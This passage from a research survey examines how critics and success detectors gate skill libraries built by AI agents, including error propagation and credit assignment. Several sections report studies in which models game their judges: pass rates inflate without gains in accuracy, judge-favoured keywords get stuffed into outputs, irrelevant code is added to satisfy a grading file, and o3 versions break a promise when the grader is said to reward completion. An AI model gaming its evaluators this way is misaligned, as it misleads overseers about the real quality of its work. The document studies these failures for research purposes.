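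The Universal Verifier's *f* was only 0.01 on a second set of 140 runs, which Rosset and colleagues' own experts labelled. The team used this set to develop the verifier, so 0.08 is the safer estimate.

The human labels used as ground truth are uncertain too. The outside annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly all from success to failure. Some had probably missed a real error, though a persuasive explanation could also have swayed them. Under their own guidelines, Rosset and colleagues judged as failures eight of 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled as successes. A critic's measured precision can therefore depend considerably on how success is defined.

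### Errors that the author and critic share

In OpenSkill, the same model writes the skill and the tests. The critic works in a separate session, where it can examine the output files but not the author's code or reasoning. This keeps the critic from simply accepting the author's arguments, but it adds no new knowledge. The same wrong formula can end up in both the skill and its test, like the misread request for three planks. The author will also have corrected the mistakes it noticed, so the remaining ones are those the model tends to miss.

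Experiments on question answering support this concern. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 language models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge and judge one another's answers. They measured the gain from a critic as its precision minus the solver's accuracy. For a skill library, this is purity minus *p*, which is eight points for OpenSkill's critic. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

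Some of the stronger models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. Critics helped more on problems like Sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, than on factual questions, where checking requires the same knowledge as answering. OpenSkill's failure on chemical similarity fits this pattern. However, the models were fairly small and judged short answers instead of working skills.

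Other results are less clear. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of finding errors in difficult mathematical proofs, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at detecting errors in its own work. GPT-5 was better at finding its own errors, but it also did worst on Gemini's work, so Gemini's errors may have been hard to find.

There is little evidence that a fresh session is enough. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code and text, each with five planted errors, and compared reviewers by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Opus scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%. Neither of the last two scores differed significantly from the fresh-session score.

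Combining models looked more promising. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two by Opus found 42.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using different models. Song also could not check some of the Opus results against the model's original output. Planted errors are a poor test of whether a model misses its own natural mistakes, since it didn't make them by accident.

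Using a different model can't remove all shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of ten language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.21. That sounds low, but the usual formula for the effective number of independent judges gives

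10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, adding more judges could never provide more information than about five independent ones (1/0.21).

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built specifically for making judgements and found that their errors were correlated, even across vendors. Possible causes include similar training and conventions that the instructions never stated. If a task description doesn't say what the user considers a success, critics from different companies all have to guess.

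## Can a language-model critic be fooled in the same way?

A language model can learn to fool a critic much as robot policies learned to fool their classifiers. An agent that builds a skill library usually has less chance to do this, because its weights stay fixed and it tries each task only a few times. The risk depends on what changes between attempts, how long the attempts continue, and whether anything corrects the critic along the way.

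Most library-building agents search briefly. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches longer and has a critic that changes during the search. The table compares it with systems from earlier sections.

| System | What the search changes | Amount of search | What happens to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a naive classifier | Policy weights | Many thousands of steps | Stays fixed |
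| Robot with VICE-RAQ | Policy weights | Many thousands of steps | Learns from the policy's own states and a person's answers |
| Voyager | A program | Up to four rounds | Stays fixed |
| OpenSkill | Instructions and scripts | Up to three repairs | Repairs and adds tests between rounds |
| CoEvoSkills | Instructions and scripts | Up to 15 repairs and five checks by hidden tests | Writes stronger tests when the hidden tests reject a skill it passed |

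### Training a model against a critic

Training a language model on a critic's verdicts is the closest parallel to the robot experiments. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made it favour the kind of answer it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

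Within 192 weight updates, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The pass rate did not inflate when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, so the judge's errors caused the inflation.

A panel of judges gave little protection. A rule that required models from three developers to agree passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. Training directly against the panel's verdict also made the wrong answers more convincing to a larger judge that was not used in the training. That judge's *f*, the share of failures it passes, rose from 0.56 to 0.85.

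The inflation was much smaller when the model could reason at length and got most answers right. The pass rate can exceed the accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so a model that is rarely wrong has little to exploit. An agent that attempts tasks near the limit of its ability fails more often, which leaves more room for inflation. Even then, exploitation isn't certain, since only three of five training runs showed it when Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma.

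Training can reinforce an error only if the model produces it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested whether this makes exploitation predictable. Before training, the researchers measured how often a model produced each kind of flawed answer and how often the judge accepted it. Over 24 training runs, a score based on both rates had a 97% chance of ranking an exploited flaw above an unexploited one, compared with 94% for the acceptance rate alone and 38% for the judge's overall accuracy. Since 38% is worse than guessing, a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will withstand training.

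### What a few tries can do

An agent can also get past a critic without any training. Suppose a task is beyond the agent, and each failed attempt has an independent probability *f* of passing. The chance of a false admission within *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

If a critic has an independent probability *f* = 0.10 of wrongly passing each failed attempt, the chance that it passes at least one is 34% after four failures and 81% after sixteen. If it instead always passes failures on one task in ten and never on the others, it will admit failures on 10% of impossible tasks, however many times the agent tries. Real critics probably fall somewhere between these cases.

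OpenSkill's *f* of 0.58 already includes the effect of retries, because the researchers measured it after up to three repairs. Four independent checks, each with an *f* of about 0.20, would produce the same figure. The repairs were not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a critic that seems fairly accurate on single attempts can pass most failures after retries.

Retries also change which tasks the agent is still working on. Suppose half its tasks are easy, with an 80% chance of success on each try, and half are impossible. Suppose also that the critic passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and that the agent stops retrying a task once the critic passes an attempt.

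| Tries allowed | Easy tasks that yield a working skill | Impossible tasks that yield a failed skill | Share of stored skills that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 10% | 86% |
| 4 | 97% | 34% | 72% |
| 16 | 97% | 81% | 54% |

The agent collects nearly all the working skills in the first few tries. After that, it mostly retries impossible tasks, and almost everything it adds to the library is a failure.

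Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They had several language models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They judged the solutions with the benchmark's ordinary tests and used a much larger set of tests to establish which were actually correct. One program that was supposed to pick out the positive numbers from a list also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they used only whole numbers.

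The false-positive rate rose with the number of tries, because the models solved the easy problems early and kept retrying the hard ones. To find the best limit on tries, the researchers gave one point for each correct program and subtracted a penalty for each false pass. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared, even when they ignored the computation used. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. The false-positive rate rose much more slowly for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

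Unlimited retries can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing programs that are correct. Weaker models also produced more false passes, so some could never match a single attempt by a stronger model. For a skill library, this suggests it may be better to give a hard task to a stronger model than to let a weaker one keep trying. People wrote the tests in this study, and the tests rejected no correct programs. The researchers left open how the results would change with tests written by a language model.

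Zhou's experiments without training suggest that a language-model judge can be much worse. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and the same model judged them without running them. When it judged one program per problem, it accepted about 47% of them, and 27% of all the programs it judged passed the hidden tests. When it could choose from all 16, it accepted one for about 88% of the problems, but its choice passed for only 29% of the problems. So at most a third of the accepted programs worked, compared with at most 57% when it judged only one per problem.

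### Revising to satisfy the critic

Most library-building agents revise their work using the critic's comments, which can raise *f* from one try to the next. The comments help the agent correct real mistakes, but they also reveal what the critic looks for.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from contract review. One language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an agent that looked for problems in contract clauses. A second model judged whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the rewritten instructions made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding problems.

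Wahi's system changed no weights, and its runs typically lasted about five iterations. The test sets were small and each figure came from a single run, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain. But many skill libraries store instructions like these, and a gate that relied on this judge would have saved the new version as a large improvement.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) reports a similar effect in essay writing. A language model revised essays in response to an evaluator's feedback, and the evaluator's scores rose while human scores fell. This happened within one context window, without any training. The severity depended on the model's size and on how much context the writer and the evaluator shared, though not in the ways the researchers expected.

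The evidence from skill libraries is weaker. Yan and colleagues tested OpenSkill on SocialMaze, the social-reasoning benchmark, with different limits on the number of refinement rounds. It scored 82.7% with a limit of three rounds, 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. They attribute the decline to the skills overfitting to the critic's tests at the expense of the real task.

That is plausible, but the differences are small and the paper gives no error bars for them. The same model scored 81.6% with no skill, so even the best setting added only 1.1 points. Repeated editing could also have damaged good instructions without exploitation of the critic. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to show that the critic's pass rate kept rising as the real score fell.

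### What the agent brings from its training

The agent's weights may stay fixed while it builds a library, but earlier training could already have taught it to aim for a grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during one reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

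A model trying to please its grader and a model trying to do the task usually behave alike. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

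| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so the later version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader on coding style, though the strength of the trend varied.

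Højmark and colleagues did not study skill libraries, and these versions of o3 are not the ones users received. But an agent with this tendency might write skills to suit its critic from the first attempt, without retries to discover the critic's weaknesses. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, a model added irrelevant code because a grading file in its workspace checked for it. This is a good reason to keep a critic's tests where the agent can't read them.

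### Correcting the critic along the way

VICE countered exploitation by adding the policy's own states to the classifier's training set as negatives. Researchers have tried similar updates with language-model judges. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, which trains a web agent's judge on attempts by the agent's current version. According to the survey, keeping a judge reliable under sustained training is still an open problem.

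CoEvoSkills applies the idea to written tests:

1. A language model writes a skill and uses it to attempt the task.
2. A critic in a separate session writes tests. It can see the task and the output, but not the skill or the first model's reasoning.
3. If any test fails, the critic explains what went wrong and the model revises the skill. The tests stay the same.
4. If every test passes, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's hidden tests. A pass ends the search.
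5. If the hidden tests fail, the model learns only that the skill failed. The critic writes stronger tests, and the search continues.

CoEvoSkills strengthens its tests only after a confirmed false pass, whereas VICE treats the policy's successes as negatives along with its failures. But CoEvoSkills does not show the critic which hidden test failed, so the critic has to infer what it missed.

Zhang and colleagues trace this process on a task to find a planet's orbital period from measurements of its star's brightness. The critic's first 15 tests wrongly passed a skill because they accepted any period within 1% of the critic's own estimate, while the hidden tests required five correct decimal places. The critic then made its tests stricter and expanded them to 20, but wrongly passed a revised skill too. With 22 tests, it was so strict that it rejected a period 0.00002 days from its own estimate,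 although the skill's period was more accurate. The next version passed both the critic's tests and the hidden tests.

False passes were common across the benchmark. The system checked skills against the hidden tests an average of 2.4 times per task across 85 tasks, and 75 tasks eventually passed. Only 75 of about 204 checks succeeded, so roughly 63% of the skills that passed the critic failed the hidden tests. This figure is higher than the error rate for first passes alone because it counts difficult tasks several times.

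### What the CoEvoSkills results measure

Removing the critic lowered the system's score from 71.1% to 41.1%, which might suggest that a critic makes a good gate. The table shows what each version kept. The background documents contain general information related to each task.

| Version | Background documents | Hidden tests accept or reject skills during revision | Critic explains failures | Tasks solved |
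|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | 71.1% |
| No critic | Yes | Yes | No | 41.1% |
| Documents only | Yes | No | No | 42.4% |
| No skill | No | No | No | 30.6% |

The version without a critic still submitted each skill to the hidden tests, up to five times. It kept a far better gate than any critic and lost only the critic's explanations and the extra repairs they made possible. The 30-point drop measures the value of that feedback. Measuring the critic's value as a gate would have required a version in which the critic alone decided when to stop. The results for the reduced versions also come from single runs.

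The hidden tests that guide the revision also score the final result. The model never sees their contents, but it gets up to five attempts at the same tests, and if no version passes them all, the system keeps the one that did best. The 71.1% therefore measures how often a skill solves the task it was written for, and is weak evidence of how well it would work on new tasks. The comparison with skills written by people, which solved 53.5%, is also less fair because the people who wrote them did not get this feedback.

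In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran CoEvoSkills with a newer model, GPT-5.5. They left out the background documents, which the system's developers had written, and started from an existing skill for each task. The system raised the number of solved tasks from 35 to 52 out of 87. Here too, revision and evaluation used the same tasks. Tan and colleagues say this was deliberate because they were studying skills for repeated use on one task.

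On the 52 tasks that the initial skill had failed, the critic passed about two versions per task, and 17 tasks were solved. Only about one in six of the versions it passed worked. These tasks had already proved difficult, so few of the candidates it judged would have worked.

Some of those 17 successes were luck. When Tan and colleagues ran the unchanged initial skills five more times, those skills solved 51 of the 87 tasks at least once in six runs, almost as many as CoEvoSkills. They then ran the final skills three more times on the 52 difficult tasks. CoEvoSkills' versions solved 13 on average and the initial skills solved seven, so the real improvement was closer to six tasks than to 17.

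Tan and colleagues also tested SkillRevise, another system that stops at the first pass. On average, only 41% of its successes held up when they ran the skills again, compared with 76% for CoEvoSkills. A gate should therefore run a skill again before storing it.

### Making the critic answer first

Zhou's most effective defence was to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the model's. On wrong answers from the trained model, this cut *f* to 0.012, while merely telling the judge to recompute the answer left *f* at 0.72. The judge in both cases was the same small Qwen model, which solved 97% of the problems when it had to answer first. It could detect the errors, but seeing a proposed answer usually swayed it.

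The method depends on the judge being able to do the task itself. For a larger judge, the method reduced the gap between the pass rate and the true success rate from 38 to 23 percentage points in the programming experiment with 16 candidates. For the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

Zhou tested answers that a judge could compare directly with its own, but many skills produce output with no single correct form. For those skills, the nearest equivalent is to set the success criteria before looking at the result, as the Universal Verifier does by writing them from the task alone. CoEvoSkills' critic writes its first tests after seeing the skill's output, so that output could influence what it checks.

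## What happens after a failed skill is stored?

A failed skill that the success detector accepts can stay in use for as long as the library exists. As *Skill-V* (2026) points out, agents that build their own libraries mostly respond to failures by adding new skills and rarely re-examine the old ones.

### How one bad skill leads to others

Suppose a kitchen robot stores a routine for opening cupboards that only pushes against the handle. The detector passed it because the door was already slightly open. The fault can spread in four ways:

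- The agent calls the routine inside a new skill, such as one for putting away a pan. The new skill fails whenever the cupboard is properly shut, however well the agent wrote the rest of it.
- The agent reads the routine as an example while writing a skill for opening the fridge, and copies the mistake. The copy survives even if someone deletes the original.
- The agent counts cupboards as mastered and stops practising them. In Voyager, for instance, a false success makes the agent less likely to attempt the task again and expose the fault.
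- The system uses the recording as training data. The policy learns to push handles. If the recording also becomes a positive example for the detector, the detector grows more likely to pass the next door that stays shut.

Some systems later train a library's contents into the model's weights. Li warns that this step can compress mistakes as well as discoveries, and deleting the stored text would then no longer remove the mistakes.

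The routes can also combine. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call error reproduction. An agent follows a wrong rule, and the system records what the agent did. When a language model later draws lessons from that record, it may write the wrong rule again, even if the original is gone.

### A small model of a growing library

A simple model, offered purely as an illustration, shows how fast such errors could build up. The agent adds skills in generations. Each new skill depends on two skills from the previous generation, picked at random, and works only if both of them work. When both parts are sound, the candidate works 80% of the time. If *q* is the share of the previous generation that works, the share of candidates that work is

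π = 0.8*q*²

The gate admits 90% of working candidates (*t* = 0.9) and a fixed share *f* of failed ones. Putting π in place of *p* in the purity formula gives the purity of the next generation:

next *q* = 0.9π / (0.9π + (1 − π)*f*)

With *f* = 0.5 and a perfect starting library (*q* = 1), π is 0.8 and the first generation's purity is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.10), or 88%. Only 77% of pairs drawn from that generation are sound, so π drops to 0.62 and purity to 74%. The table continues the calculation and compares other values of *f*.

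| *f* | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Gen. 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 92% | 90% | 89% | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 87% | 82% | 78% | 74% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 74% | 59% | 41% | 22% | 0% | 0% |

Purity can level off above zero only where the next *q* equals the current one, which requires

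(0.72 − 0.8*f*)*q*² − 0.72*q* + *f* = 0

This equation has a solution between 0 and 1 only if *f* is below about 0.25. Purity levels off at about 69% when *f* is just under that value, but eventually falls to zero when *f* is just over it, because each failed skill in the library produces more failed candidates and the gate admits a fixed share of them. This decline is hard to detect in the early generations. With *f* at 0.3, the first generation is 92% pure, only three points below the figure for a gate whose purity holds steady.

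The outcome also depends on the library's starting purity. At *f* = 0.2 the equation has a second solution, at 41%. If a library started below that, its purity would fall to zero, even though the same gate keeps a good library at 88%.

Since only the ratio of the two rates matters, the same limit applies to any gate with *f*/*t* below about 0.28. From the error rates given earlier, the ratio is about 0.12 for the Universal Verifier, 0.26 for the GPT-4o critic on WebArena and 0.72 for OpenSkill's critic. Those critics judged other kinds of work, so the comparison is only rough.

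### What the model leaves out

Several of these assumptions make the library more fragile than a real one. The collapse depends heavily on each skill needing two others. If each needed only one, purity at *f* = 0.5 would level off at 69%. If each needed two but the agent noticed and rewrote a broken part half the time, purity would level off at about 73%. Drawing parts from the whole library instead of the latest generation would slow the decline but not change where it ends.

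Redundancy also helps. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted distorted records in the memory of an agent that answers questions about earlier dialogues. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence for the answer, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images still supported it. An agent with two independent ways to open a cupboard should be similarly protected if it tries the second when the first fails.

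The model also treats every skill as either working or broken, whereas many faults matter only in some situations. *Skill-V* describes stored rules that are so broad they allow ineffective actions or so narrow they exclude good ones. The cupboard routine works on any door that is ajar. A fault like this does less damage than the model implies, but it is harder to notice because the skill sometimes succeeds.

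Holding *f* constant may be too optimistic. A detector that passed a faulty part could pass a skill built on it for the same reason. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) found in a simulated tray task that *f* can rise even when the training labels are perfect. A policy trained only on attempts that had truly succeeded produced fewer "hovers", a kind of failure that the visual judge sometimes accepted. But the judge accepted a larger share of the remaining hovers, because most of them were below the tray's rim, where the camera showed them less clearly.

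### Agents that imitate their own records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurements of one route, imitation. It studies agents that store a record of each task and what they did, then retrieve the most similar records as examples for the next task. These records are less general than skills, but an agent that reads a stored skill before writing a new one uses it in much the same way.

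The study covered three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It faced 2,392 questions and retrieved four records for each.
- AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next three seconds. It faced 2,000 situations and retrieved one record for each. A plan counted as a success if its average distance from the true path was below a set limit.
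- The CIC-IoT agent identifies the type of network attack from measurements of internet traffic. It faced 1,200 cases and retrieved three records for each.

Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and followed one of four rules for adding more. The strict rule simulates a careful human reviewer by comparing each result with the ground truth.

| Rule for adding records | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
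|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add only what matches the ground truth (strict) | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The strict rule gave the best result for every agent, and adding everything gave the worst. The differences were small for the CIC-IoT agent, where the first three rules were within eight answers of one another.

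EHRAgent's results show that a library can help even when most of it is wrong. Its language-model check was just the agent's own signal that it had finished. The memory grew by 1,781 records, but with an accuracy of 31.4%, the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly. At most 42% of the added records could therefore be correct, and at least 63% of the failures must have been stored. Accuracy still nearly doubled compared with adding nothing, perhaps because a program with a wrong final answer can show how to search the right tables. The share of correct records evidently doesn't determine on its own whether a library helps, since AgentDriver did worse than with its original memory even though, by the same arithmetic, up to three quarters of the records it added under its language-model judge could have been good.

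Xiong and colleagues also measured how closely the agents followed their records. They compared how similar a new task was to the retrieved one with how similar the two outputs were. For EHRAgent, they measured output similarity with a tool that detects copied code. Outputs were more similar when the tasks were more similar, which they call experience-following. They also found this pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On its own, this is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

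A second experiment, on AgentDriver, provides much stronger evidence. The researchers repeated each run with the same retrieved records but replaced the stored paths with the true ones, so the runs differed only in whether the records were correct. The agent immediately performed worse with its own records under every rule. The gap widened over time when the agent added everything or relied on the language-model judge. Under the strict rule, the gap gradually closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the true paths.

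This establishes that errors in stored records cause later errors. It is less clear that the errors compound, getting worse each time they are copied. AgentDriver began with correct records and retrieved more of its own as the memory filled, so the gap could have widened even if each error had spread only once. In a further test, the researchers added random noise to the initial records and the agent stored nothing new. Performance still fell quickly within 500 tasks, so bad records can lower performance without any feedback loop.

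### Planting an error and following it

Propagation can also be measured by inserting a known error. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested this with a chain of calculations. At each step, a model read a summary of its earlier work, did the next calculation and wrote a new summary that left out the original source. After one wrong subtotal was planted, about seven of the next eight steps came out wrong, both for a small Llama model and for Claude Sonnet. Without the planted error, none did. Correcting the error at the end recovered the right total less than a fifth of the time. The chain resembles a series of skills that call one another, with no independent source to consult.

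The effect was much weaker when Wang and colleagues planted wrong skills. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for 30 tasks in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. The two skills in a pair served the same purpose, but one contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, then attempted the tasks:

| Skills supplied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
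| Correct | 40% |
| Incorrect | 20% |

The agent failed about one more task in 30 with incorrect skills than with no skills. Most of the harm came from losing the 17 points that correct skills would have added. A model can ignore written advice that doesn't match its observations, but a program that calls a broken function inherits the fault. This suggests the rule "works only if both parts work" applies better to libraries of code than to libraries of advice. The test was small, however, and Wang and colleagues didn't track what the agent would have stored next.

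Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, followed a store over many rounds. Their agents answered factual questions using records drawn at random from the store, then wrote the answers back. Nothing left the store. In the main experiment, 90% of the records were false at the start. Most runs ended with a store that was either nearly clean or almost entirely false, and only 3.6% of 220 runs ended in between.

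These two outcomes resemble those of the skill model, and here too a threshold separates them, this time on how readily the model copies a false record it retrieves. Chen and colleagues measured this tendency and, by comparing it with the threshold, correctly predicted whether the store would improve or worsen in 353 of 360 runs on real facts. When every retrieved record was false, the models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best.

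One version had a gate that checked new answers for consistency, and every model's store became about 99% false because the check favoured the false majority. An agent that judges new skills by their agreement with old ones would run the same risk. Even a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended with an almost entirely false store in all 20 of its runs. Retrieving records by similarity instead of at random changed the share of runs that ended this way by 50 percentage points.

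### When the only evidence is a lower score

Studies of real skill libraries rarely control the contents so closely. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 166 office tasks, such as filling in spreadsheets and extracting data from scanned documents. The tasks form 20 families, each with a shared workflow. A model begins each family without skills and works through eight or nine tasks in order of difficulty. After each task, it receives the errors the verifier found and can add, revise or delete skills, with no gate to test the changes.

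Zhao and colleagues report that once a model has stored an incorrect skill, it often repeats the same mistake in later tasks. Li calls this "incorrect-skill drift". Zhao and colleagues base the finding on their analysis of the models' runs, but do not report how many skills were incorrect or how often the mistakes recurred.

One skill that they print, though not as a case of drift, shows how such a fault might enter a library. The skill is for filling a spreadsheet with a Python tool that writes formulas without calculating their results, so it includes a script to add the missing results. According to its comments, the script handles lookups, arithmetic and statistics, but its code handles only formulas that refer directly to another cell. In the workbook that led to this skill, only 12 of the 167 formulas are of that kind. A later agent that trusted the comments would leave the other 155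 without results. It would probably notice, because the skill also includes an instruction to check for missing results afterwards.

Six of the 11 models solved more tasks when they could build a library, one solved the same number and four solved fewer. Three of those four solved just one fewer. The fourth, GPT-5.3 Codex, dropped from 87 tasks to 77 while using stored skills on 85% of tasks, more than any other model. Drift would produce this pattern, but skills that were merely distracting could too. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed to correct the faulty skills and rerun the tasks, as Xiong and colleagues did with AgentDriver's records.

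Wang and colleagues' main experiments have a similar limitation. They compared agents that stored the guidance they wrote for each task with agents that discarded it and kept only records of their attempts. Storing the guidance lowered success in all four settings. The largest drop was from 54.7% to 26.7%, for Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks, and the smallest was from 96.0% to 92.7%. Errors in the stored guidance could have spread to later tasks, but the guidance could also have been right for one task and unsuitable for the next.

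In a separate test on an online-shopping benchmark, having GPT-5.5 assess each skill before storage raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. This suggests that the content of the skills was part of the problem, although there were no data for estimating the uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues also looked for error reproduction by tracing each new skill's ancestors, the stored skills the agent was using when it produced the records from which the new skill was made. They flagged a skill as harmful if success was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, skills with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. They treat this as an association only. Some skills may have been flagged because the agent used them on harder tasks, and it may have used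 their descendants on hard tasks too.

A self-improving agent can also get worse without storing anything false. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes agents with limited library space that drop their least-used skills. When the tasks changed from geometry to number theory, new skills gradually replaced geometry skills that still worked. A lower geometry score would then be a sign of forgetting.

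*TimeEvo* (2026) explains that after an update, an agent can fail some tasks it used to solve and solve others it used to fail, and that the two effects cancel out in the final score. Admitting a failed skill could therefore do real harm without lowering the score, so a steady score doesn't show that the library is healthy.

### Training on false successes

When a system trains on its stored attempts, a false success changes the model's weights. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) isolated this effect in a language model trained by reinforcement learning on its own majority-vote answers. The model improved at first, then quickly got worse. Before the collapse, its majority answers became steadily less accurate, so it was training on more and more errors. When the researchers masked the wrong answers, performance stayed stable, which is good evidence that those answers caused the collapse.

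The damage isn't always so severe. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable verdicts, includes a study that replaced correct reference answers with mistakes typical of the model. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. In another study from the review, training with judges that were 81% accurate or less made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

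For robots, the evidence is less direct. *V-CAGE* (2026) describes a system that generates robot training data by running programs in simulation. A simple version labels an attempt successful if the program ends without an error, even when the object has slipped from the gripper. The full system adds a vision-language model to remove such cases, and reached a 100% success rate. The paper attributes this result to purer data, but it infers that purity from the final score.

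*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* comes closer to testing the cause. It reports separate experiments showing that a judge whose verdicts depend on the robot's state can affect what the policy learns, although the size of the effect varied substantially between settings.

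## Can later checks find and remove a bad skill?

An agent that stores a skill after one success can learn much more about it from later use. Suppose good skills succeed 90% of the time and faulty ones 30%, and a new skill is equally likely to be either. If it succeeds in only two of its next five uses, it is about 38 times as likely to be faulty as good. The system can therefore tolerate some mistakes by the gate if it tracks later results and acts on them. To do that, it must determine whether each later task succeeded and which skill was responsible.

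### Which skill caused the failure?

A kitchen robot tries to put away a pan, using one skill to open the cupboard, another to grip the pan and a third to put it down. The pan ends up on the floor, but that result alone doesn't show which skill is faulty.

The simplest rule gives every skill retrieved for a task the same mark, based on whether the task succeeded. *SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to calculate a skill's "fitness", the share of tasks that succeeded when the system retrieved that skill. Fitness therefore also depends on how hard the tasks were and which other skills the system retrieved. A useless skill retrieved only for tasks the agent solves 90% of the time gets 0.9, while a skill that raises success on hard tasks from 10% to 40% gets 0.4.

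*AECG* (2026) describes a more cautious rule. When only the overall result is available, the system divides credit for a success equally, but blames no skill for a failure until more specific feedback identifies the cause. This protects good skills from unfair blame, but a bad skill can also avoid blame for as long as the cause stays unknown.

If skills are programs that call one another, the system can trace the calls. Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, describe PSN, a Minecraft agent that records the state of the game before and after each call. When a task fails, a language model works down from the main program through the skills it called and proposes repairs. Skills that didn't run aren't blamed, but the model can still blame the wrong one among those that did. *MASkills* (2026) relies even more on a model's judgement. A critic estimates what would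 have happened without each skill, and the system doesn't rerun the task to check.

An experiment can directly test whether a skill helps. In *Not All Skills Help* (2026), the system includes or omits each skill at random over many trials, then compares the results with and without it. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea during training, comparing attempts at the same task. A skill then can't score well just because it appears in easy tasks or alongside good skills. But a standard comparison needs about 385 runs with the skill and 385 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%, although the same runs can test many skills at once.

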